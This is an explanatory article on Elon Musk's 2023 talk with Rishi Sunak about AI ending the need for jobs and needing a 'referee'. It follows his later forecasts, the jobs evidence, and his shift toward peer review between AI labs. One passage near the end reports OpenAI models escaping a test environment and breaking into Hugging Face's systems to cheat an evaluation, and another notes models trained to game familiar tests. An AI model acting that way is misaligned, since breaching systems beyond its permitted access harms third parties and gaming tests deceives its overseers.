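# Elon Musk's 2023 conversation with Rishi Sunak: his claims about jobs and an AI referee, and what followed

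## What did Musk say about jobs and a referee in November 2023?

On the evening of 2 November 2023, Elon Musk told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that AI would bring a point where nobody needs a job, and that AI developers, like sports teams, should have a referee. Sunak was interviewing him before an invited audience at Lancaster House in London. The conversation closed the AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting of governments, companies and researchers that Sunak had called at Bletchley Park.

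Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and owned the social media platform X, formerly Twitter. He had warned for nearly a decade that AI could threaten human survival, as Henshall (2023) recounted in TIME's *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*. He was a founding co-chair of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, and left it in 2018. In March 2023 he and more than 1,000 others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and in July he launched his own AI company, xAI, as Taylor (2023) also reported in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future where 'no job is needed'*. Some critics thought Musk had wanted the pause so that he could catch up with OpenAI, according to *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023), a Financial Times report that ran in The Irish Times.

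xAI gave its first model, Grok, to a group of testers on the weekend after the summit, GZERO Media (2023) reported. The company promised to work on safeguards against catastrophic misuse but published nothing about the model's hazardous capabilities, as the research group behind the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* (2023) pointed out that week. Its director was an adviser to xAI, so this was hardly a hostile witness. Musk therefore came to London both as a man who feared AI and as one of the developers whom a referee would have to watch.

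### The summit and its testing statement

A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) complained in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations building it, and said the public should not have to rely on them "marking their own homework". He did not want to legislate yet, arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. Instead, he wanted to build expertise inside government, and he announced a new testing body, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

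According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would test advanced models and do research, but it was not a regulator. It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies would share information with the institute voluntarily. Ministers hoped that its tests would work as an early warning system.

On the first day of the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the risks of AI. On the second day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed with AI companies to collaborate on testing the next generation of models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official statement from that session. Developers accepted a responsibility to devise and run safety tests and to deal with the weaknesses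 they found. Governments accepted an "increasing role" in ensuring that people who do not work for the developer also test models, both before and after release. Governments also planned to pay for public testing capacity, share results with one another where that was safe, and work towards common standards.

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, explained the reasoning to MPs six days later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said that private companies lacked the secret knowledge needed to test a model for the worst cyber or biological threats, and that competition was reducing the time for testing. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and Clifford doubted that commercial pressure would allow such a delay again. He said China's absence from the testing session was deliberate, because Western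 and Chinese AI companies did not serve each other's markets.

The statement was not binding. It recorded what its signatories acknowledged and planned, but it set no penalty and did not require any company to hand over a model or hold back a release. Clifford described the deal to MPs in firmer terms than the published wording, as an agreement by companies to work with governments on testing before they released their next models. Forrest (2023) reported in *Sunak clashes with Elon Musk* that when reporters pressed Sunak on the lack of binding rules, he replied that regulation should first have an empirical basis. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, welcomed the plan in a press release from the UK government (2023), but added that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

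The official text lists xAI among the companies present. The Financial Times report in The Irish Times lists seven participating companies without xAI, but the reporters wrote only that the signatories "included" those seven, so the omission proves little. Whether xAI had agreed to open its models to anyone is harder to establish. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023) includes praise for the institute from executives of seven AI companies, none of them from xAI. The news site UKTN (2023) reported Sunak as saying that the companies at the summit, including xAI, had granted Britain "privileged access" to their technology. But in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) welcomed an agreement by "the companies here today" to deepen that access, and did not name them.

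### Two statements about a referee

People often conflate two things that Musk said on successive days. On 1 November, at Bletchley Park, he told reporters that the aim was "a third-party referee, an independent referee", which could observe the leading AI companies and at least sound the alarm. He said he did not know what fair rules would look like, but "you've got to start with insight before you do oversight" (James 2023, Reuters).

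Musk explained the sequence more fully that day in an interview with the PA news agency, which appeared in The Journal's *AI 'one of the biggest threats' to humanity, warns Elon Musk* (2023). He said neutral third parties would first learn what the companies were doing. Rule-makers would then propose rules "in concert with the AI companies", much as the teams in a sport might agree on what was fair.

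Musk was in no hurry to reach the second stage. Villegas (2023), in *Elon Musk calls for the AI summit to establish 'third-party referee'*, reported his worry that governments would "jump the gun". Two unnamed sources went further in *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing to help manage risks* (2023), saying Musk had told fellow attendees that companies were better placed than governments to uncover problems and could pass their findings to lawmakers. That account is second-hand, though it fits his public remarks about timing. It fits less well with an independent referee, who would learn little if the companies looked for problems themselves and chose what to report.

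At Lancaster House the next evening, Musk said the right model was "for government to be a referee". He argued that most software needs no government oversight because a crashing phone app is not a catastrophe, but that government has a role when a digital superintelligence could endanger the public. Newcomers in Silicon Valley feared that regulators would slow them down and annoy them. Musk agreed about the annoyance, but said experience had shown that "having a referee is a good thing" and that nobody proposes playing sport without one.

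Two published transcripts of the conversation are imperfect, but both match the video clips on Dailymotion for Musk's best-known lines, about the value of a referee and a time when no jobs are needed. The edited transcript in the magazine Skeptic (2024) omits parts of the exchange and prints as a question what seems to have been Musk's statement that superintelligence poses a public risk. The machine transcript accompanying Metacast's *Latest* (2026), a podcast repost of the recording, is fuller but has many errors.

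Musk also told Sunak that he disagreed with less than one percent of regulations. A New Statesman writer who was in the room compared this with a post from less than a month earlier, in which Musk complained that regulation was slowly strangling civilisation. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and Musk made the friendlier one on stage with the prime minister.

Sunak then asked whether governments could build expertise fast enough. Musk thought AI was becoming five to ten times more capable each year, a pace governments were not used to. But even without firm regulations or enforcement powers, he said, having insight and being able to "highlight concerns to the public" would be very powerful. Sunak said he hoped to do better than that, and Musk replied "Hopefully," according to Metacast's record of the exchange.

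### Five questions to ask of a referee

Musk's comparison with sport can be extended beyond what he said. A football referee plays for neither team. A league appoints and pays him, so a team that dislikes a decision cannot sack him. He has a clear view of the pitch, watches during the game, and can award a penalty or send a player off. Without any one of these, the players would have much less reason to obey him. The same things matter for a referee of AI developers: who it is, who chooses and pays it, what it can see, when it looks, and what it can do.

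| Question | Musk on 1 November | Musk on 2 November | UK AI Safety Institute at its launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is it? | An independent third party, public or private | Government | A body inside the UK government |
| Who chooses and pays it? | No answer, though companies would help to make the rules | No answer, but by implication the state | The UK government |
| What can it see? | What leading companies "are doing", without detail | "Insight", without detail | What developers agree to show it |
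| When does it look? | No answer | No answer | Before and after release |
| What can it do? | Sound the alarm, with rules to follow later | At a minimum, warn the public | Test models and share findings, with no say over releases |

Musk changed his answer about who the referee would be, but barely changed his answer about what it could do. On both days he wanted, at a minimum, a body that could observe AI developers and speak up about what it saw. There is a reasonable case for starting there, since officials who do not understand a technology will write bad rules for it, and a public warning can come sooner than a law. But a developer can ignore a warning, while a footballer cannot ignore a red card. A referee with no other power also depends heavily on its access to developers' work, because it can only warn about what it has seen.

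Musk was vague on that point, but his comments on open-source models are relevant. He said that a neural network is a gigantic file of "inscrutable numbers". People can't tell what it will do by reading it, so they have to run it and test it. By that reasoning, a referee needs working access to the model, not just a company's description of it. Sunak wanted testers to have access during training and before release, and remarked that Musk seemed to agree. Musk neither confirmed this nor objected.

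### The jobs prediction

Sunak raised the subject of jobs because the public asked him about it more than about any other aspect of AI. He gave his own answer first, saying that AI was already creating jobs and that people were using it more as a "co-pilot" than as a replacement. He cited an MIT study that found roughly 60 percent of jobs at the time had not existed forty years earlier. He said the government's task was to provide good schooling, and retraining at any point in a career, so that workers could keep up.

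Musk did not address any of this. He began by saying that, for the first time, there would be something smarter than the smartest human. He said it was hard to say when, "but there will come a point where no job is needed". People could still have a job if they wanted one "for personal satisfaction", but "the AI will be able to do everything". He compared this to having a magic genie that grants unlimited wishes, which he called both good and bad, and said one of the challenges would be finding meaning in life.

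Musk also said that people would have a "universal high income" rather than a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. He predicted an age of abundance with no shortage of goods and services, and said AI would be a leveller because everyone would have access to it.

Musk claimed that jobs will become optional, which some coverage simplified to a claim that they will disappear. His claim assumes that machines will be able to do all the work and that everyone will be well off without wages. The second does not follow from the first. If machines do the work, the income goes first to whoever owns them, and Musk named no tax, payment or form of shared ownership that would spread it. He relied on everyone having access to AI, which he compared to a genie.

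Sunak replied, "I'm someone who believes work gives you meaning," and asked where people would find drive and motivation without it. Henshall quotes this passage, which Skeptic omits. Musk joked that he sometimes wondered why he was working until three in the morning when he could wait for the AI to do it. More seriously, he said that many jobs are dangerous or tedious, and that people still enjoy racing one another although machines are faster.

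The two men were partly arguing from different assumptions. Sunak's evidence came from earlier technologies, which destroyed some kinds of work and led to others that nobody had foreseen. That pattern holds only as long as people can do the new work better or more cheaply than machines can. If AI can do everything, it can do the new jobs too, and retraining does not help. The disagreement therefore depends on whether Musk's premise will come true, and when. He gave no date. His only figures were for the growth of AI's capability, including a tenfold rise that he expected in 2024, and he did not say how he was measuring it. Employment statistics for any one year cannot refute his forecast, though they can show whether it has started to come true.

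The setting did not help anyone press Musk for details. The talk lasted about 50 minutes, and X streamed it later rather than live, according to ITV News' *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will bring a time when 'no job is needed'* (2023). Business leaders in the audience could ask questions, but journalists, who sat at the back, could not. The New Statesman called it a "fawning, softball interview". In the Spectator, Gray (2023), in *The banality of Elon's chat with Rishi*, found it amiable and essentially banal. The opposition Labour Party criticised Sunak for saying that people should be more willing to give up a regular pay cheque and start a company. A few hours before the talk, Musk had posted a cartoon that mocked governments for warning about AI while secretly hoping to build it first. On stage he thanked Sunak for the summit, and Sunak did not ask him about xAI.

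## Is AI making jobs optional, as Musk predicted?

By December 2026 AI could do far more paid work than when Musk spoke, but most adults still needed a wage, and no government was offering them a high income instead. His prediction combines three claims: that AI will be able to do all work, that people will then not need jobs, and that everyone will have a high income. Some of these could come true without the others. AI might do all the work while people without wages went hungry, or a modest state payment might make jobs optional without making anyone well off.

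The 2023 version had no date, so nobody could score it. Musk has since added one.

### How the forecast got a time limit

At the Viva Technology conference in Paris in May 2024, Musk said "in a benign scenario, probably none of us will have a job". He put the chance of that scenario at 80 percent, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk expects AI will replace all human jobs*, but still gave no date.

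Musk put a time limit on his prediction on 19 November 2025, at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington. He said work would be optional in the long term, and "maybe it's 10, 20 years", as quoted in Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*. He compared having a job to growing vegetables in the backyard, which some people enjoy although going to the shop is easier. Eleven days later, on the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath's podcast, he shortened the estimate to less than 20 years and perhaps as little as 10 or 15, Fortune (2025) reported. He also said people could play the recording back in 20 years and check, which would be in late 2045, according to NDTV's *Working Will Be Optional In Next 20 Years*.

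Musk made nearer-term claims on the Moonshots podcast in January 2026 (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). He said AI could already do "probably half or more" of white-collar jobs. He predicted that Tesla's Optimus robots would be better surgeons than any human within three or four years, and that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. He also expected artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that matches people at most mental work, in 2026. Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement* pointed out that in 2024 he had expected it in 2025.

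Musk attributed the number of people still in white-collar jobs to inertia. He argued that companies go on employing people until a rival that uses more AI forces them to stop. This is plausible, but it also makes his claim hard to disprove, since he can put any lack of job losses down to inertia.

Musk's tone was milder at the White House on 29 September 2026. When he promised everyone better medical care than he gets himself, a reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk replied that "jobs have always changed" (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). He added that unemployment had not risen and that demand for workers was strong (Kanchwala, 2026, *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*).

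Both times, Musk illustrated his point with the offices full of people who once did calculations by hand. In January he argued that companies run entirely by AI would "demolish" the rest, just as a spreadsheet beats a building full of clerks. In September he argued that old jobs disappear and nobody misses them. The history supports the September argument better, because the clerks' successors found other work. But they could do so only because computers did one kind of task, and Musk predicts machines that do every kind.

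### Can AI do all the work?

The Remote Labor Index is one of the most direct tests of Musk's claim about white-collar jobs. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published it in October 2025, about two months before the podcast came out. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Half had taken more than 11 hours. AI agents received the same briefs and files as the freelancers, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The judges found the best agent's work acceptable on 2.5 percent of the projects.

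That is far below half. But the test is hard. An agent gets no credit for doing nine tenths of a project, and many of the projects involve video, sound or 3D models, which AI was weak at then. The test also leaves out work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues. The agents tested are now more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

The research group METR measures progress differently. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. When METR introduced the method in March 2025, that length was about an hour for the best model and had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Musk was right about the direction of progress and, for programming, close to right about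 its pace.

Still, most employers would not accept a 50 percent success rate from an employee. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, while much office work has neither. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, expects AI to transform most of the jobs it affects rather than eliminate them, according to International Business Times UK's *Artificial Intelligence Will Take Over Desk Jobs 'Like Lightning' in Resurfaced Clip* (2026).

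Automation of physical work is further behind. Musk says AI needs humanoid robots to "shape atoms", and Tesla has repeatedly delayed production of Optimus. The economist Ioana Marinescu told Fortune (2026) that she agrees with Musk that full automation will come eventually but doubts his timetable. She said robots are expensive and specialised, and that after two centuries of building machines, each further improvement tends to be harder. Musk would reply that AI software, AI chips and mechanical dexterity are all improving exponentially, and that a robot's usefulness is the product of the three. If dexterity alone improves more slowly than he expects, plumbers and nurses will be needed long after programmers.

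### Do people need jobs any less?

Layoffs are weaker evidence for Musk's prediction than they look, because work is not optional for someone who loses a job and urgently needs another. Labour statistics can show whether employers need fewer people, but Musk also predicted that people would work only if they wanted to.

US unemployment was 3.7 percent in November 2023, when Musk met Sunak. *The September Jobs Report Is Here* (Arcand, 2026) reports that it was 4.2 percent in September 2026 and that employers added 29,000 jobs that month. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026) reports a rate of 4.0 percent in November 2026, though payrolls shrank by 6,000. Musk's remark at the White House was roughly right, because unemployment has barely risen in three years. But hiring has stalled, which hurts people looking for their first job more than people who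 already have one.

There was earlier evidence of this among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied records from a large American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. The Yale Budget Lab, whose October 2025 report Fortune cites, found no "discernible disruption" in the labour market as a whole. Both findings can be right, since young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce.

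British unemployment has risen more, from about 4 percent in late 2023 to 5.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025. AI is only one possible cause, because the government also raised employers' payroll taxes in April 2025. *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of 8 percent net job losses from AI in Britain over 12 months. That estimate comes from a survey of companies already using AI and cannot apply to the whole economy. About 34 million people work in Britain, so an 8 percent loss would be some 2.7 million jobs, more than the total number of unemployed.

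Call centres should be among the first places where AI affects employment, since chatbots do much the same work. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, the workforce data company Revelio Labs (2026) found employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. That is a slow fall over almost three years for an occupation so exposed to AI. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Yet the Philippine industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

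Company announcements give another measure. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). American employers have about 159 million people on their payrolls:

208,000 ÷ 159,000,000 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

That is about one job in 760 over three and a half years, or roughly 5,000 layoffs a month, in a country where employers typically lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people a month.

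The ratio doesn't count jobs that companies cut by not replacing people who leave, which may be the main way that AI affects beginners. It also leaves out freelancers who lose clients. And it depends on the reasons companies give for layoffs. Some may cite AI to make ordinary cost-cutting sound modern, while others may not mention it, to avoid bad publicity. The ratio also excludes jobs that AI creates. Goldman estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend, which is more than all the layoffs it counted. But those jobs mostly go to people other than those losing work, and many will end when the buildings are finished.

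### If machines could do everything, would anyone still pay people to work?

On the day he met Musk, Sunak said that AI could let a welfare caseworker do "a week's work in an hour". Data Center Dynamics asked why the department would not then cut its staff by a factor of thirty. If the number of cases is fixed, the department needs far fewer caseworkers, but if faster casework means that more people get help, or get better help, it may keep many of them.

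Sunak's broader case rested on the history of new kinds of work, but he was wrong that 60 percent of jobs were less than 40 years old. He seems to have meant *New Frontiers*, a study by the MIT economist David Autor and three colleagues that first appeared in 2022. They compared lists of job titles that the US Census Bureau had compiled since 1940 and found that about 60 percent of workers in 2018 were in kinds of work that had emerged after 1940. That is a period of 78 years, almost twice as long as Sunak said, so new work appears more slowly than he suggested. The study is also less reassuring than his summary, because it found that automation had reduced demand for labour more since 1980 than in the four decades before, while technologies that assist workers had not become any better at raising it.

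Some economists think people would keep paid work even if machines were better at everything. They cite comparative advantage, the principle that explains why a country trades even when it could make every product more efficiently than its partners. The blogger and economist Noah Smith applied it to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024).

Suppose an AI system can earn $100 an hour doing research, or give ten lessons in the same hour. Each lesson costs $10 in lost research income. A human teacher who gives one lesson an hour can charge up to $10 and still find pupils, although the machine teaches ten times faster. This works because the machine's time is scarce and has a better use.

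If companies build so many chips that an hour of the system's time costs only $1, a lesson from the machine costs 10 cents, and the human teacher can charge no more than that. She still has a comparative advantage in teaching, so she has useful work to do, but she can't live on the pay. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reached a similar result in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model, AI can do all essential work, and a person's wage cannot exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them.

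The dispute is therefore about how scarce computing power, energy and robots will be, and how much extra customers will pay for human work. Musk's own example of sport, where people still race although machines are faster, is the best argument that human work will survive, but very few people earn a living as athletes.

Other economists doubt that anything like full automation is close. Kanchwala quotes an estimate by Daron Acemoglu of MIT that AI will add only about 1 percent to the economy by 2035. Acemoglu made the estimate in 2024 and assumed that AI would take over about 5 percent of tasks within ten years. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the estimate challenges Musk's timetable, not Musk's description of a fully automated economy.

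### Who would pay for a universal high income?

In 2023 Musk didn't explain how a universal high income would work, and Data Center Dynamics suspected he did not want to face the idea that billionaires might have to share. When Peter Diamandis, the host of Moonshots, asked him in January 2026 how it would work, Musk said, "It's not like I got this all figured out." His best guess was that prices would fall as machines produced more. Diamandis asked whether the state would tax companies' profits and share them out, and Musk answered by advising listeners not to save for retirement, because in 10 or 20 years it wouldn't matter. Later in the conversation he said he hoped the government could "just issue people free money".

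He was more definite in April, writing on X that "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" was the best response to unemployment caused by AI (The Washington Times, 2026). He argued that there would be no inflation because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods and services by far more than the cheques increased the money supply.

The logic is sound if people keep spending at the same rate. If the money supply then rises by 20 percent in a year and output rises by 30 percent, average prices should fall by about 8 percent. The philosopher Karl Widerquist, who studies basic income, called the prediction possible but "wishful thinking" in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026).

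One difficulty is timing. Musk has not said how large the cheques would be, but if each of America's roughly 270 million adults received $60,000 a year, about the pay of a typical full-time worker, the total would be some $16 trillion, or around half of the country's current annual output. Prices would soar if the government created that money before the robots arrived, but if it waited, people who had already lost their jobs would get no cheques in the meantime.

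Some things also stay scarce however many robots there are. Musk predicts that money will disappear, but he has not answered Fortune's (2025) question about what would then decide who gets the larger home in the better location. Falling prices don't solve the problem of income either, because someone with no money can't buy even very cheap goods.

Income from automated work goes first to the machines' owners, so it can reach everyone else only through taxes, public ownership or gifts. Other AI executives have been more willing than Musk to say which they favour. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax if job losses are large and permanent, and Sam Altman of OpenAI now favours giving citizens an ownership stake in AI (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). In Britain, the investment minister Jason Stockwood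 said in January 2026 that some form of basic income would be needed to "soft-land" declining industries. He had earlier suggested funding it with a tax on technology companies.

Marinescu's worry is political. She told Rogelberg that once people know who has gained from AI, the winners may ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. Musk would be one of those winners, since he expects Optimus to provide most of Tesla's value. This makes his advice on retirement particularly odd, because a pension is the only share most people own in the companies that would profit from automation. If he is right that machines will replace jobs but wrong about the cheques people will receive, they will need those savings even more.

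### Two claims with numbers in them

In January 2026 Musk still spoke of AI improving tenfold each year, the top of the five- to tenfold range he had given Sunak. He has never said how he measures improvement, and whether AI is improving that fast depends on the measure you choose.

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train leading models, as the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 | 4 to 5 times |
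| Length of task a model can do, doubling every seven months (METR's trend for 2019 to 2025) | About 3.3 times |
| The same, doubling every four months (METR's faster trend from 2024) | 8 times |

On these measures, Musk's range was somewhat high for 2023 and reasonable for the period since, though growth may now exceed it. METR (2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. These measures don't show that AI becomes ten times more useful each year or takes ten times as many jobs, since a model that goes from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks may still fail at the part of a job that an employer cares about most.

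Musk also said that open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed ones by 6 to 12 months. According to Skeptic, he reasoned that if AI improves fivefold a year, a model that is a year behind is five times worse. By the same arithmetic, a model that is six months behind is about 2.2 times worse. His estimate of the lag was good for its time, since Epoch AI put it at about a year in 2024 and around three months by October 2025. At the end of 2026, the best open models are Chinese and remain some months behind the best public ones. They are further behind the strongest systems, because leading American companies have models they have not released.

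## What has Musk said about regulating AI since then?

The open letter Musk signed in March 2023 called for governments to impose a moratorium if AI laboratories refused to pause. Since his conversation with Sunak, he has kept saying that AI is dangerous, but his view of who should check it has changed. In 2024 he backed a state bill with legal penalties. By July 2026 he wanted rival companies to review each other's models, with government stepping in only as a last resort.

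### Support for a law in California

Musk gave his clearest support for binding rules on 26 August 2024, when he posted on X that California "should probably pass" a bill called SB 1047. He said the decision was a "tough call" and would upset some people. He also wrote that he had argued for more than 20 years that AI should be regulated like any other technology that could endanger the public.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm or threatened public safety. This oversight was close to the referee Musk had described to Sunak, with the power to penalise as well as warn.

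OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month after Musk's post, partly because it singled out the largest models rather than the riskiest uses. Musk could not have known about the veto when he wrote the post, and his company, xAI, was building models of the size the bill covered.

### What xAI accepted and what it fought

xAI's legal positions are not always Musk's personal opinions, although he controls the company. In July 2025 xAI had to decide whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI announced on X that it would sign only the safety chapter. It described other parts of the Act and the code as "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright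 provisions as "over-reach".

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, while Meta did not sign. xAI must still comply with the law on transparency and copyright, but it has to show its compliance in some other way. The chapter it accepted is the one that most resembles a referee, because signatories agree to assess severe risks, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and report to the EU's AI Office.

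In the United States, xAI has challenged state laws in court. In December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI argued that this would give away trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI is also fighting a Minnesota law that restricts the use of AI to make nude images of people without their consent. After one court refused to block that law, xAI asked again in mid-September 2026 (Legum, 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*).

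Neither lawsuit concerns testing for catastrophic risks. This is consistent with the distinction Musk drew for Sunak between ordinary software and superintelligence, but also with the simpler explanation that xAI resists the rules that would cost it most. The company faces numerous other lawsuits over sexual images that people made with Grok, so the Minnesota law addresses a problem involving its own product.

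### Rivals as referees

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily let the government examine unreleased models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that OpenAI told officials about its plans and its models' capabilities before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, but said it did not expect such previews to become standard.

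On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more formal arrangement, in which an industry-funded standards body would test frontier models before release and the federal government would oversee it. The reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become binding, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Hassabis modelled the body on FINRA, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Musk publicly endorsed the idea, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*.

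Less than a week later, Musk proposed a looser arrangement in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, published on 23 July. He said the leading AI companies should hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. Each company should also give its rivals a week or two to review a model before releasing it, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". He said the government should act only if a reviewer flagged a problem and the developer was not working to fix it.

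Musk's reason was that someone in government who "isn't driving the frontier of AI" would find it hard to judge a release. He wanted the system to start "immediately", because he thought even six months was a long delay at AI's current pace. He was prepared to work with Sam Altman of OpenAI, whom he had been fighting in court, "for the good of the world type of thing". He also wanted Chinese developers to take part and the companies to report risks to both Washington and Beijing, according to *马斯克呼吁AI实验室携手审查安全问题* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

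Musk added practical details on 14 September, in a conversation at the All-In Summit, a conference run by the All-In podcast. Li (李) published a Chinese translation in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*. Companies would let competitors run their own safety tests on their models through an API, the connection that lets outside software send requests to a model. Musk said that nobody can mark their own homework, an image Sunak had used in 2023, and compared the developer to a writer who stops seeing the mistakes in a manuscript. He also worried that developers train models to do well on familiar tests without making them safer. Several companies with different tests would be harder to satisfy.

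The five questions about a referee show how much this differs from what he told Sunak and from the body he had endorsed a few days earlier.

| Question | Musk at Lancaster House, 2023 | Musk's peer review, 2026 | Hassabis's standards body, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is it? | Government | Rival AI companies, including Chinese ones | A new American body |
| Who chooses and pays it? | No answer, but by implication the state | No answer, but presumably each company pays its own testers | The industry pays and the federal government oversees |
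| What can it see? | "Insight", without detail | Unreleased models, through an API | Frontier models |
| When does it look? | No answer | A week or two before release | Before release |
| What can it do? | At a minimum, warn the public | Raise the alarm, with government as a last resort | Test models, perhaps with binding force later |

The 2026 proposal is much better on access and timing, on which Musk offered almost nothing in 2023, but worse on independence, because under peer review every referee is also part of the industry being judged.

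### Would peer review work?

Musk is right that the leading companies have expertise most officials lack. Their staff know how models fail and can quickly design a difficult test. But he underestimates what governments know, including the secret information about cyber and biological threats that Matt Clifford had mentioned to MPs. Governments can also hire specialists, as Britain did for its AI Security Institute.

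Rivals also have reasons to be dishonest. If a company can delay a competitor's launch by a month by raising a doubtful warning, it gains a month of sales, so it has a reason to exaggerate. But the competitor will review that company's next model and can retaliate. After a few rounds, both may decide it is safer to go easy on each other, and the public would then get favourable reviews from companies that had stopped looking hard. Regular calls between competitors about unreleased products could also help them coordinate launch dates, which would concern competition authorities.

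A related worry is that reviewers would steal technology, for example by training their own model on the answers of the one they were testing, a technique known as distillation. Musk said this would show up in the logs. A very large number of suspicious requests might, but the logs would not record what a company learns from seeing a rival's model two weeks early, such as what is possible and when to bring forward its own launch.

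The workload would also be heavy. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released models within the previous month. If each of the four released one model a month and reviewed the other three's models, each would have three reviews to do every month. At two weeks per review, every company would nearly always be testing at least one rival's model, and often two at once.

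Some dangers also arise before a review would begin. While Musk's interview was awaiting publication, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. Musk later cited this incident as a reason for peer review. But a review in the two weeks before release would come too late to stop a model from escaping during its developer's own tests, so a referee would have to monitor those tests too.

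Even as a last resort, government intervention would require the technical judgement that Musk thinks officials don't have. If a reviewer reports a flaw that the developer insists it has dealt with, an official has to decide who is right. A government that intervenes only in the hardest disputes needs more expertise than one that checks routine paperwork, and it would have had less practice.

Musk compared his plan with the American film industry, which created its own age ratings to head off government censorship. The studios' trade association runs a separate ratings board whose raters are parents. Because rival studios do not rate each other's films, this system is closer to Hassabis's proposal than to Musk's.

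Musk could also have built on the Frontier Model Forum, where six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, share information about vulnerabilities and threats, though not unreleased models. xAI was not a member when he said that cooperation should begin immediately.

### "Dario is right"

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Musk first called this part of a "psy op" (psychological operation) and said it seemed like a setup. According to Legum, Musk quickly changed his tone, took credit for having long warned about AI, and more or less agreed that AI had a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction.

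On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work could catch up. He also wanted them to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to doing this, and OpenAI followed, as the Associated Press reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026).

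Musk replied on X, "Dario is right." Bates (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, and Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, both reported this as support for a slowdown. Musk did not say in the post which part of the essay he meant, and unlike Altman in his reply, he promised nothing on behalf of his own company.

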